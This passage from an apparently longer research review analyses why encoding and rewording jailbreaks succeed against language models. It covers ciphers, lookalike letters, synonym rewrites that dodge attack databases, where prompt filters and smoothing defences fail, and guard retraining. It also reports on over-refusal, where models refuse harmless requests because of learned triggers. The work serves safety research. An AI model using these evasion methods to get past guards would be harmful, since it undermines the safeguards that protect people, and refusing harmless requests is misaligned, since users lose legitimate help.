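They also infer the interval's limits, *a* and *b*, from the target model's own refusals and harmless answers instead of measuring them independently, so the finding that attacks succeed between these limits is partly true by definition. A stronger test would separately measure what the model can read and what it recognises as harmful, then use those measurements to predict the results of new attacks.

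Wang and colleagues offer one check. Their formula predicts that success rises with repeated attempts along almost the same kind of curve that Hughes and colleagues observed. But differences in difficulty between requests can also produce such a curve, so the match is weak evidence for an interval.

### Evidence from attack studies

Several studies have nevertheless found that attack success peaks at a middle level of encoding complexity. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) found this pattern in older models, which refused more often when the encoding was simpler and gave more incoherent replies when it was more complex. *Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that success fell when an attack stacked too many encodings, as the model became less able to recover the request. *MetaCipher* (2025) reports that safeguards tend to detect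 very simple ciphers, while models may misread very complicated ones.

In the 2024 study, Gemini models showed no peak and became easier to attack as the encoding got simpler. The 2025 study probably exaggerates the rise from the lightest level, because the researchers tested only requests that had resisted every single encoding in an earlier trial.

Hidden terms show a related pattern. *ICO* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on four models succeeded more often when the model recovered more of the original meaning. Between the lowest and highest levels of recovery, the share of replies that fully answered the original request rose by about 1 percentage point in one model and 23 in another. The target model also judged how much meaning it had recovered, so its misunderstandings could affect the measurements of both recovery and success.

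This result supports an upper limit on edit strength, since an attack is less likely to work if the model can't tell what a hidden term stands for. A model that works out that "lantern" means "multiplied by" may still answer the question. Success was highest when the model recovered the whole meaning, so the result doesn't show a peak.

Huang and colleagues also propose an alternative to mismatched generalisation, which they call "computational overload". On this view, decoding the prompt and writing the answer use up much of the model's limited computation, leaving too little to check whether the request is harmful. If safety training simply didn't cover a code, adding examples in that code should help, but if the model is overloaded, a code that takes a lot of work to read could remain a problem even when it is familiar. The researchers found that scores on a general knowledge test fell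 steadily as the encoding became harder. This shows that encodings impair the model's general performance, but doesn't show that they weaken its safety check.

### Small models often answer something else

A jailbreak success rate can fall because a model recognised more requests as harmful or because it understood fewer of them. Maddula (2026) separates these outcomes in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*. Maddula put 300 harmful requests into seven forms and sent them to five small models released between 2023 and 2025. The table omits the few replies too garbled to classify.

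| Form of the request | Harmful help | Safe reply | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Added emojis | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Added invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Lookalike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Numbers in place of letters | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Several changes combined | 2.4% | 62.4% | 34.5% |
| Standard computer encoding | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

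The models gave harmful replies to the plain requests in 343 cases. When Maddula encoded the same requests, none of those cases produced a harmful reply, and the model misunderstood the request in 299 of them. Mistral 7B, for example, answered an encoded request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. An evaluator who counted only harmful replies would have concluded that encoding made the models safer.

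These results are good evidence that jailbreak success falls as edits get heavier past the peak, but they can't show much about whether it rises before the peak. Mistral 7B gave 85% of the harmful replies and answered 91% of the plain requests, which left little room for any rewrite to do better. The study also had no harmless prompts for comparison. On the most heavily altered prompts, the automatic judge recorded misunderstandings more often than a human checker did, so the 65.6% figure may be too high.

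Bin Safi found the same problem with requests in unfamiliar scripts. Ten open-weight models refused an average of 93% of harmful requests in Arabic script but only 25% when the same requests were in Latin letters. However, 64% of the replies to the Latin versions were off topic, so the low refusal rate overstates the jailbreak's success. Across 12,000 replies to requests in ordinary and altered scripts, only 116 (1.0%) contained specific, usable harmful content. The share did not exceed 4.5% for any combination of model and altered script.

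### Meaning that models recover but don't use

Bin Safi's recovery tests, in which a model can show what it understands without answering the request, suggest that these models could read the altered scripts. Qwen3-4B chose the right meaning for 78.5% of the Arabic requests in Latin letters. Yet it refused only 5% of them, compared with 94% in Arabic script, and most of its other replies were off topic.

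Some of the correct choices were lucky guesses. After the correction for guessing given earlier, Qwen3-4B recognised about 71% of the requests, still far more than it refused or answered on topic. For Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, the correction lowers the score from 42% to about 23%, close to the 21% of requests that it refused or answered on topic. The evidence that models fail to use what they can recover is therefore strong for some models but not for all ten.

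Models refused only 18% of the requests for which they passed the recovery test, and 8% of the others. A model that can identify a request's meaning when asked may not do so while writing a reply.

Bin Safi then had five models convert the altered text back into its usual script and sent each model its own conversion as a new request. Refusals increased in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and script. With Hindi requests in Latin letters, for instance, Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%, compared with 100% for the same requests in their original script. Models that converted the text more accurately generally recovered more of their refusals (a correlation of 0.62).

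This complicates the usual account of mismatched generalisation. The models' safety training applied to the requests once the text was in a familiar script. Under that account, a model should also follow the disguised request without its usual safeguards, but these models usually didn't follow it at all.

The account may fit larger models better. The largest model tested, Gemma-3-27B, gave usable harmful content for 4% of the Arabic requests written in Latin letters, the highest rate of any model for that script. Bin Safi tested no leading commercial models, which may recover the meaning of more requests but also refuse more of them.

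### Refusing the format instead of the request

High refusal rates can also mislead. In the interval model, an attack class closes when the language model recognises every harmful request it can read. The class can also seem closed because the language model refuses everything in a certain format, harmful or not.

Zhang and colleagues sent four small, older models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, each in both plain text and lookalike letters. All four models could decode the lookalike letters, scoring 88% to 98%.

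| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Under encoding, Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so the fact that it refused more harmful requests than any other model does not show that it was the safest. Qwen refused slightly fewer harmful requests but still answered most of the harmless ones.

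Besides unusual letters, the encoded prompts contained wording that told the model to expect an encoding, so Zhang and colleagues tested that wording around plain text. In two models, the wording accounted for the loss of discrimination between harmful and harmless requests, while in a third the letters did. The effect also depended on the encoding. With a different set of unusual letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. Blanket refusal in one format is therefore poor evidence that a model will recognise the same requests in another.

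### Capability loss in stronger models

Small models often fail because they can't handle a heavy rewrite. A May 2026 Anthropic study by Zhu and colleagues shows that this limits stronger models less. The study tested 28 attacks, most from experienced testers who had tried to break real safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, and the rest used methods such as role play, injected instructions and optimised strings.

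The researchers applied the attacks to five sets of harmless multiple-choice science questions and compared the scores with those for the unaltered questions, much as the 2025 jailbreak tax study did. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, since an attacker would look for the most effective one. The table, calculated from the study's reported accuracies, shows the average share of normal accuracy that each model lost and lists three of the five question sets separately.

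| Model | All five sets | Biology knowledge | Graduate-level science | DNA cloning problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 33% | 39% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 14% | 27% | 30% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 7% | 18% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6 | 11.4% | 6% | 17% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7% | 2% | 6% | 25% |

The average loss fell with each step up in capability. Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking came from the cloning problems, where its accuracy dropped from 97.0% to 73.2%. Its average loss on the other four sets was about 3.5%.

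Better decoding explains much of the improvement. Zhu and colleagues examined three of the models' replies to the graduate-level questions and found that decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (0.793). They also found that Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Asking the model to decode the text before answering most often worked best for the two Opus 4.5 and 4.6 thinking configurations that the researchers highlight, while Haiku 4.5 more often did best when asked for the answer directly.

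Attacks that added more tokens tended to cause greater capability loss, with a rank correlation of 0.69 overall. This held within each group (0.59 for ciphers and 0.72 for other attacks), so the difference between the groups doesn't fully explain the overall correlation. How unusual the text looked to a language model made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for length. This suggests that the amount of material to process matters more than its strangeness, which fits the idea of overload. However, the experiment measured answer quality, so it can't show whether overload also weakens refusals.

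Accuracy generally fell more on questions that required more reasoning. The researchers estimated the need for reasoning by how much a model's score improved when it could reason before answering. The improvement averaged 1 percentage point for biology knowledge and 25 points for graduate-level science. Across all models, attacks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on the biology set and 21.8% on the science set. Haiku 4.5 lost a lot of accuracy on every set, probably because it often failed to decode the question and so never got to reason about it. The pattern is suggestive at best, because there were only five sets and they also differed in subject and length.

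Longer tasks may be even harder to complete under these attacks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals carried out biology research tasks as an agent, and nine attacks reduced its score by an average of 40%. The agent often switched back to plain text during the cipher attacks, so the test doesn't show what a more skilled attacker could achieve.

The study is also limited to one family of models, and it assumes that losses on harmless questions apply to harmful ones. It measured capability loss separately from whether an attack gets past the safeguards, and most of the 28 attacks don't defeat Anthropic's current guards. In the interval model, the main results are evidence about *b*, where understanding fails, and not about *a*, where recognition fails.

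A smaller test used 25 harmful biology prompts to see which attacks got past a guard. Some complex ciphers got past it in 52% to 92% of cases but reduced the model's capability by about a third, the trade-off expected from the peak argument. Most of the other attacks rarely got past the guard, regardless of how much they reduced capability. The exception, mentioned earlier, left the question itself unchanged and evaded the guard with almost no loss of capability, so an attacker doesn't always face this trade-off.

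### How the peak moves as models improve

As models get better at reading disguised text, *b* rises and heavier rewrites become usable. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the newest models can communicate in codes in which the previous generation produced only gibberish. Huang and colleagues had already found that the more capable model in a family tended to have a higher peak success rate.

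Better reasoning can help a model both recognize harmful requests under heavier encodings and follow prompts that are more heavily encoded. When Nguyen and colleagues switched on reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, the model seemed better at resisting the simplest encodings. But jailbreak success now peaked at heavier encodings and reached a higher rate, presumably because the model could follow prompts that had previously confused it.

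The earlier invented numbers show why the height of the peak depends on both limits. The standard deviation is still 0.10:

| Change in the model | *a* | *b* | Best mean degree | Chance at that mean | Chance at a mean of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 38% | 38% |
| Understands more | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.475 | 79% | 67% |
| Understands and recognises more | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.575 | 20% | 4% |

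For both improved models, the best attack is a heavier rewrite than before. If only understanding improves, the best attack also succeeds much more often. If recognition improves almost as much, the best attack succeeds less often and the old rewrites almost stop working, so a test that reused them would miss the remaining weakness.

No study has measured both limits independently on a current leading model, so it isn't clear which of these cases is closest to reality. The evidence that understanding has improved is much stronger. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak will degrade a leading model's answers when they argue that the model is safe.

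## Defences that filter or alter the prompt

If capable models can follow heavy rewrites, developers can't rely on rewriting to degrade the answer, but they can add a step before the model that blocks a suspicious prompt or changes its text. Every such defence assumes something about how attacks edit a prompt, for example that the result looks unusual or stops working after small changes. Most of these defences date from 2023 and 2024, when researchers worried most about optimised strings appended to a plainly worded request. Assumptions that hold for those strings often fail for rewritten prompts.

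### Flagging text that looks unusual

A perplexity filter assumes that attacks look strange. It runs the prompt through a language model, which estimates how likely each token is given the ones before it, and blocks the prompt if its perplexity exceeds a threshold:

PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*x*_t | *x*_1, …, *x*_(t−1)))

Here *x* is the prompt, *n* is its number of tokens, and *P* is the probability the model assigned to token *x*_t. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

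A filter that measures the perplexity of a whole prompt can miss a short stretch of gibberish in a long one. If 90 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and ten appended tokens have a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 37. Some filters therefore score short windows of text separately and block the prompt if any window scores too high.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions on five small models that are now historical. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every plainly worded request in AdvBench. The filters caught nearly all the optimised strings, but the whole-prompt version also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed version flagged 8.9%. The researchers considered these rates too high to justify blocking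 flagged prompts outright and suggested passing them to another defence.

They also gave the attacking program a second goal, to keep perplexity low, but meeting both goals proved difficult. At the strongest setting at which the attack still worked, only 20% of its strings passed the windowed filter.

That difficulty applies to programs that search for a string token by token. A person or language model writing a story produces fluent text easily. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter, tested on older Gemini models with attacks hidden in emails, worked extremely well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that even some optimised attacks were hard to detect by perplexity. One attack raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 prompts, and the prompts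 varied so much that any threshold would have produced many false alarms or missed attacks.

In the arithmetic example, a filter would probably flag "Jung vf 17 gvzrf 24?" and let through the question about the hall with 17 rows of 24 seats. It could also flag a harmless message in the same code.

### Changing characters and taking a vote

SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that optimised attack strings usually stop working if a few of their characters change. The defence makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each, and sends every copy to the model. A judge then decides which replies are jailbreaks. If more than half are, the defence returns one of those. Otherwise, it returns one of the safe replies.

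The probability that the defence holds is:

*P*(safe) = Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N*−*t*), summed from *t* = ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*

*N* is the number of copies, α is the probability that a given copy gets a safe reply, and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies, five safe replies are enough, because the jailbreaks are then not a majority.

| Chance of a safe reply per copy | Ten copies | Twenty copies |
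|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 98% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% |
| 30% | 15% | 5% |

The vote makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely. If changing characters breaks the attack most of the time, the defence is nearly certain to hold after the vote. But if each copy has only a 30% chance of a safe reply, the vote raises the attack's success rate from 70% to 85%, and adding more copies raises it further.

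The method worked well on the attacks that inspired it. Without a defence, optimised strings succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, both 2023 models. With enough copies, the method cut both rates to below 1%. It only halved the success rate of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, against Vicuna and GPT-4.

Random changes can also damage harmless prompts. "What is 17 times 24?" has 20 characters, four of them digits. Changing two characters at random would hit at least one digit in about 37% of copies, and the model would then probably answer a different question. Changing 5% of characters lowered Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%. With heavier changes, the model sometimes replied that the question was a jumble of words and symbols, and some judges counted that reply as a jailbreak.

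Robey and colleagues' mathematical guarantee requires an attack to fail whenever at least *k* characters of the added string change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this condition on the same two families of small models and found that success declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. For one combination of attack and model, they fitted this curve:

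success rate ≈ 0.292*e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

On the curve, the attack's success rate is about 4.4% when six characters are changed, and the rate never falls below 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore propose a weaker condition that allows the attack a small probability ε of success after *k* or more changes. This makes the guarantee more realistic for appended strings. They note that PAIR's prompts would need more changes to reach the same ε.

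For a fluent rewrite, there may be no useful *k*. A model can still read "A hall has 17 rowz of 24 seets", and changes heavy enough to make the question unreadable would make harmless questions unreadable too. A prompt encoded with a letter shift is also fairly robust to character changes, because changing one letter corrupts only that letter after decoding.

### Erasing part of the prompt

Erase-and-check is designed for attacks that sit in one place and can be removed to leave the original request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest version, in which a program deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the defence blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

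If an attacker appends a string of *d* tokens or fewer, one of the shortened versions must be exactly the original request. This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how clever the string is:

detection rate on *P* + *s* ≥ detection rate on *P*, for every string *s* of at most *d* tokens

The filter based on Llama 2 recognised 92% of the plain requests (*P*) in AdvBench, so the defence would catch at least 92% of them whatever short string was attached. The defence let through 97% of 520 harmless prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens.

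Checking many versions of a prompt gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors were independent, 21 checks would produce a false alarm for 19% of harmless prompts. The true figure should be lower, because the versions overlap and the errors are therefore unlikely to be independent.

An attacker can also scatter tokens throughout the prompt. The defence then has to try every combination, and for a 50-token prompt there are 20,875 ways to delete up to three tokens. Even with a small, fast filter, Kumar and colleagues needed an average of 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens.

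The guarantee covers a few rewrites that leave the original request intact. For example, a version of the defence that deletes text from any position could expose the request in "I'm checking my daughter's homework. What is 17 times 24?" The guarantee doesn't cover the question about the hall, because no deletion turns it into "What is 17 times 24?", though the filter might still recognise the request in some fragment.

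### Rewording the prompt

A paraphrase defence assumes that rewording a prompt breaks the attack. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt once before it reached the target model. The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to the rates for plain requests without an attack (5% and 31%). On Alpaca, which complied with 95% of plain requests, it fell only from 96% to 88%. Paraphrasing had removed the string that the attack appended, so the result depended on whether the model would refuse the remaining request. The defence also made answers to harmless instructions about 10% to 15% worse.

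*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that combines rewording with a vote. The defence makes several altered copies of the prompt using seven kinds of change, including paraphrase, summary, translation and a change of tense, and can learn which to use for each prompt. The table shows some of the results on a version of Vicuna. The AutoDAN attack evolves readable, handwritten jailbreaks. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older model's.

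| Defence | Optimised strings | PAIR | AutoDAN | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Character changes | 0% | 46% | 56% | 58.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 62.8% |
| Paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 76.0% |
| Summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 63.1% |
| Changes chosen for each prompt | 2% | 20% | 26% | 84.4% |

Erase-and-check did surprisingly well against the readable attacks, although its guarantee doesn't cover them. Ji and colleagues attribute its poor score on harmless prompts to a high false positive rate, so it may have stopped readable attacks largely by blocking many prompts, whether harmful or not.

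The table makes all the defences look stronger than they would be against an adaptive attacker. Every attack prompt had already worked on the undefended model, so changing the prompts could only lower the success rate. When PAIR attacked the defended model directly, its success rate fell from 76% without a defence to 64% with paraphrasing, 38% with summarising, and 34% with changes chosen for each prompt.

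Paraphrasing does little against PAIR because it preserves the meaning that the attack depends on. To be usable, the defence has to preserve the meaning of harmless prompts, and because it can't identify them in advance, it has to preserve the meaning of every prompt. The model answers the question about the hall because of what it means, so a faithful paraphrase, such as "How many people can sit in 17 rows of 24 seats?", will probably get the same answer. If all the copies carry the attack, a vote among them can't remove it.

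The conflict isn't absolute, because a defence doesn't have to preserve every part of the meaning. A summary might reduce the question about the hall to "17 × 24?", which leaves out the hall but still calls for the same answer, and the test model would refuse it. Ji and colleagues say summaries worked better against PAIR partly because they can strip away its fictional settings. However, summaries also drop details that honest users need.

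### The August 2026 audit

The strongest evidence about newer models comes from an August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues. They tested whether these defences stop jailbreaks written in fluent language on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The 100 prompts came from more than 40 public sources and included role play, hypothetical scenarios and paraphrases. The guard model Llama Guard 3 classified the replies, and people checked some of its labels.

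The audit also included a defence that hides 30% of the tokens, asks the model to fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven restored copies. It relies on this process removing an attack's odd tokens. In fluent text, however, the model can often infer the missing words from those around them. For example, it can easily rebuild the question "A hall has 17 ___ of 24 seats. How ___ seats does it have?"

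The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | Character changes | Erase-and-check | Masking and refilling | Paraphrasing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
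| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% | 10.66% | 16.00% | 11.53% |

A sixth defence, a monitor for conversations split over several turns, faced different attacks, so its results aren't comparable.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that the defences fail because they rely on assumptions that fluent prompts violate. They wrote down what each failure should look like before examining the results, which makes the explanation more convincing. For example, they predicted that erasing more text wouldn't help, and the success rate was 13.16% whether the defence erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. But an exact match across three sets of 600 tests would be surprising if the models had answered afresh each time, so the three figures may come from the same replies.

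The averages are weak evidence of how much any defence helps. Four of the six models refused every prompt even without a defence, so no defence could improve their results. A defence that halved the attack success rate on the other two would have lowered the mean by less than seven percentage points.

The perplexity filter's results give an idea of how large the noise is. Its detector flagged nothing in 3,000 tests, yet the mean success rate was 11.53%, 1.8 points lower than without a defence. This drop is about as large as the 1.84-point rise with character changes, and not much smaller than the 2.67-point changes with paraphrasing and masking. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered 803 of the tests, which may explain some of the drop. But a filter can only block prompts, so it can't explain why Gemma's success rate rose from 0% to 5%. Erase-and-check, as Kumar and colleagues designed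 it, can't explain DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 11% either. Random variation in the replies, errors by the judge or differences in the setup are more likely causes.

The same problem affects the claim that defences can make models less safe. Pratap and colleagues emphasise that character changes raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 by 14 points, from 24% to 38%. They suggest that the typos disrupted the wording the model had learned to refuse. The vote could also have amplified a tendency to comply. However, the rate on Phi-4 fell by 13 points with the perplexity filter, even though the filter detected nothing. The 14-point rise had a *p*-value of about 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time, and the study made 30 such comparisons without adjusting for their number.

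The evidence that masking helps is stronger for Granite, where the success rate halved from 56% to 28% (*p* < 0.001). However, the reported rates exclude 43 of the 600 masking tests, which ended in errors. On Phi-4, the success rate rose from 24% to 36%, so masking doesn't reliably help a vulnerable model.

The attackers in the audit used prompts already in circulation and didn't adapt them to any defence. That strengthens the evidence against the defences, since an attacker who knew the defence could probably do better. But the audit has no results for optimised strings on the same setups, which would have confirmed that each defence worked as intended. It also has no results for harmless prompts, which would have shown how much each defence impairs ordinary use.

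The audit therefore gives good reason to doubt that these defences reliably stop fluent rewrites, but its results can't be used to rank them. Results differed much more between models than between defences. For these prompts, choosing a model that refused them without a defence mattered more than adding any of the defences.

### Matching against known attacks

Matching prompts against known attacks relies on new attacks resembling old ones. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and compares each new prompt with the most similar ones. If none is close enough, a language model compares the prompt with summaries of 30 papers on attack methods. The system also checks the target model's answer and adds any attack caught only at that stage to the stored collection.

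The two checks on the prompt caught 93.1% of attacks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a 2023 model. They also flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, including a request for a one-day tour of Rome that resembled a stored prompt about planning a trip. That stored prompt looks harmless too, so an automatically gathered collection can include harmless prompts by mistake.

The whole system caught every prompt based on some well-known role-play templates, but only 75.6% of those from PAIR, which vary more. Its stored prompts and summaries already covered PAIR and several other attacks in the test, so the results mainly show how well it recognises known methods. In the arithmetic example, a stored question about 17 rows of 24 seats would probably match one about 17 rows of 24 chairs, but might not match "A farmer fills 17 boxes with 24 eggs each. How many eggs is that?"

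Chang and colleagues tested this weakness with 1,440 jailbreak prompts. They had a language model replace words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until each prompt no longer resembled any stored attack. The table shows how many prompts got through each stage.

| Stage | Original prompts | After synonym changes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaded the stored prompts | Not reported | 232 (16.1%) |
| Passed both checks on the prompt | 6.9% | 48 (3.3%) |
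| Produced a jailbreak | 4.9% | 20 (1.4%) |

The changes helped some prompts evade matching, but the attack succeeded less often overall. Chang and colleagues suggest that the edits removed features that had made the prompts effective. Consistent with this, about 71% of the original prompts that passed both checks produced a jailbreak, compared with 42% of the altered ones. Repeated substitutions may also have changed the meaning of the requests, which the study doesn't report checking separately.

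The result doesn't show that adaptive attackers do worse. An attacker could keep the original prompts that worked and alter only those that failed, so the success rate should be at least about 4.9%. The program also stopped as soon as a prompt evaded the stored collection, whereas a more capable attacker would keep rewriting until the prompt passed every check and the target model gave a useful answer.

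### Which edits each defence can address

No study has tested all these defences on every type of rewrite, so the following table relies partly on how each one works.

| Defence | Edits it can address | Edits it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Appended gibberish and encodings that look unlike prose | Synonyms, stories and other fluent rewrites |
| Character changes with a vote | Strings that depend on exact characters | Anything the model can still read with typos |
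| Erase-and-check | Short additions that leave the original request intact | Rewrites that contain no plain version of the request |
| Masking and refilling | Isolated odd tokens | Text that the model can restore from context |
| Paraphrasing with a vote | Appended strings | Disguises that depend on meaning |
| Summarising with a vote | Appended strings and settings that a summary drops | Stories whose details are part of the request |
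| Matching | Reused templates and close variants | New disguises and prompts reworded to look different |

Combining the defences would cover more types of edit, but it would also add up their false alarms and overhead. It would still miss softly worded, original requests such as the one about the farmer's eggs. That question is ordinary English, still works after typos or paraphrasing, contains no separate attack text to remove and needn't resemble anything in a database. To block it without blocking ordinary questions, a model or guard has to recognise that answering it means calculating 17 times 24.

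## Training models and guards to ignore wording

Instead of altering the prompt, developers can train the model or its guard to judge a request in the same way however someone words it. This aim has two halves. If *V*(*x*) is the verdict on a prompt *x*, either "refuse" or "answer", then:

*V*(*x*) = *V*(*y*) if *x* and *y* make the same request

*V*(*x*) ≠ *V*(*z*) if *x* deserves a refusal and *z* deserves an answer, however similar their wording

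The first half is easy to achieve alone. A guard that flags every prompt, or no prompts, never changes its verdict when the wording changes. In the arithmetic example, a guard should treat "A hall has 17 rows of 24 seats. How many seats does it have?" the same as "What is 17 times 24?" It could do this by flagging every prompt about rows of seats, but it would then also block "A hall has 17 rows of 24 seats. Which ones have the best view?"

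### Training a guard on three wordings

Karne's study of explicitness found that guards often miss softly worded requests. Karne also retrained one of these guards, Qwen3Guard, using 450 of the study's 647 harmful requests and keeping the other 197 for testing. Karne trained each version of the guard on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, then reset its threshold to give a 1% false positive rate, as in the main study.

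The table shows averages over three training runs. The first column of results covers the 105 test requests that Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly. The "alarming words" column covers harmless questions such as how to kill a computer process. The last column averages results over 24 sets of harmful prompts from other sources.

| Training examples | Answered requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged | Other harmful prompts caught |
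|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as first written, ordinary prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus hard harmless prompts | 91% | About 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Three wordings, plus matched harmless prompts with alarming words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

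Training on three wordings of the harmful requests almost fully achieved the first half of the aim, but the guard now flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Adding three wordings of harmless prompts removed most of these false alarms, and the guard still caught 89% of the answered requests.

The hard harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection of safe requests that models tend to refuse. Training on them left the result on Karne's own test almost unchanged but undid the whole improvement on the other harmful prompts. When Karne added them to the training data for the guard trained without rewording, it caught only 4% of the answered requests.

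The mix of training examples helps explain this. At first, every deliberately indirect example was harmful, so indirect wording strongly predicted harm. After the reworded harmless prompts were added, half of these examples were harmless, and indirectness no longer predicted whether a prompt was harmful. Karne describes the OR-Bench prompts as indirect too. If all 1,350 are counted, only a third of the indirect examples were harmful, and the guard could learn to treat indirectness as a sign of safety.

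In the last version, Karne added safe requests containing alarming words to the training data, again in three wordings each, and penalized the guard for scoring harmless prompts differently from the original guard. These changes roughly halved the false alarm rate on safe requests with alarming words, but it was still well above the original guard's 0.4%.

Lowering the original guard's threshold would not have worked as well as retraining on the answered requests. Karne writes that this guard needs a false positive rate of 5% to 10% to match the retrained versions, but even at 10% it caught only 68% of these requests. The improvement on harmful prompts from other sources is less impressive. The original guard caught 53% of them when its threshold was set to flag 2% of ordinary prompts, nearly matching the 55% caught at 1% by the guard trained on harmful and harmless requests in three wordings.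 The original guard also raised fewer false alarms over alarming words.

The results on Karne's own requests may therefore be partly due to a shared style, since the same language-model procedure produced the training and test rewrites, although the requests themselves were different. The guard trained on both kinds of request in three wordings caught 36% of rewrites that used persuasion, such as appeals to expert authority, up from 8% before training but far below 89%.

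Karne repeated the main comparisons with Llama Guard 3, an older guard, and found the same pattern. Training on three wordings of harmful requests raised the share of answered requests it caught from 5% to 99%, but it then flagged 38% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless counterparts to the training data reduced this to 1.3%. The pattern is therefore not specific to Qwen3Guard, but both tests used the same target model and single-turn English requests.

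### Needless refusal and its triggers

Chat models can learn similar shortcuts. Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless cues that a model learns to associate with refusal. They removed the harmful parts of training requests and reworded what was left (see the section on light edits). The first rewording kept every person, object and action. The second could drop one of them, and the third could drop several. The table gives the refusal rates for a version of Llama 3, now an old model.

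| Training | Harmless remainder | First rewording | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Refusals only | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Refusals and harmless instructions | 71.4% | 70.6% | 64.3% | 45.4% |

After training on refusals alone, the model refused nearly everything in this test, even requests very different from those in its training data. Adding harmless instructions to the training data helped it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but not enough. The first rewording reduced refusals by less than one percentage point, so the model was not simply reacting to exact words. It responded consistently to different wordings of the same harmless request, but usually by wrongly refusing them.

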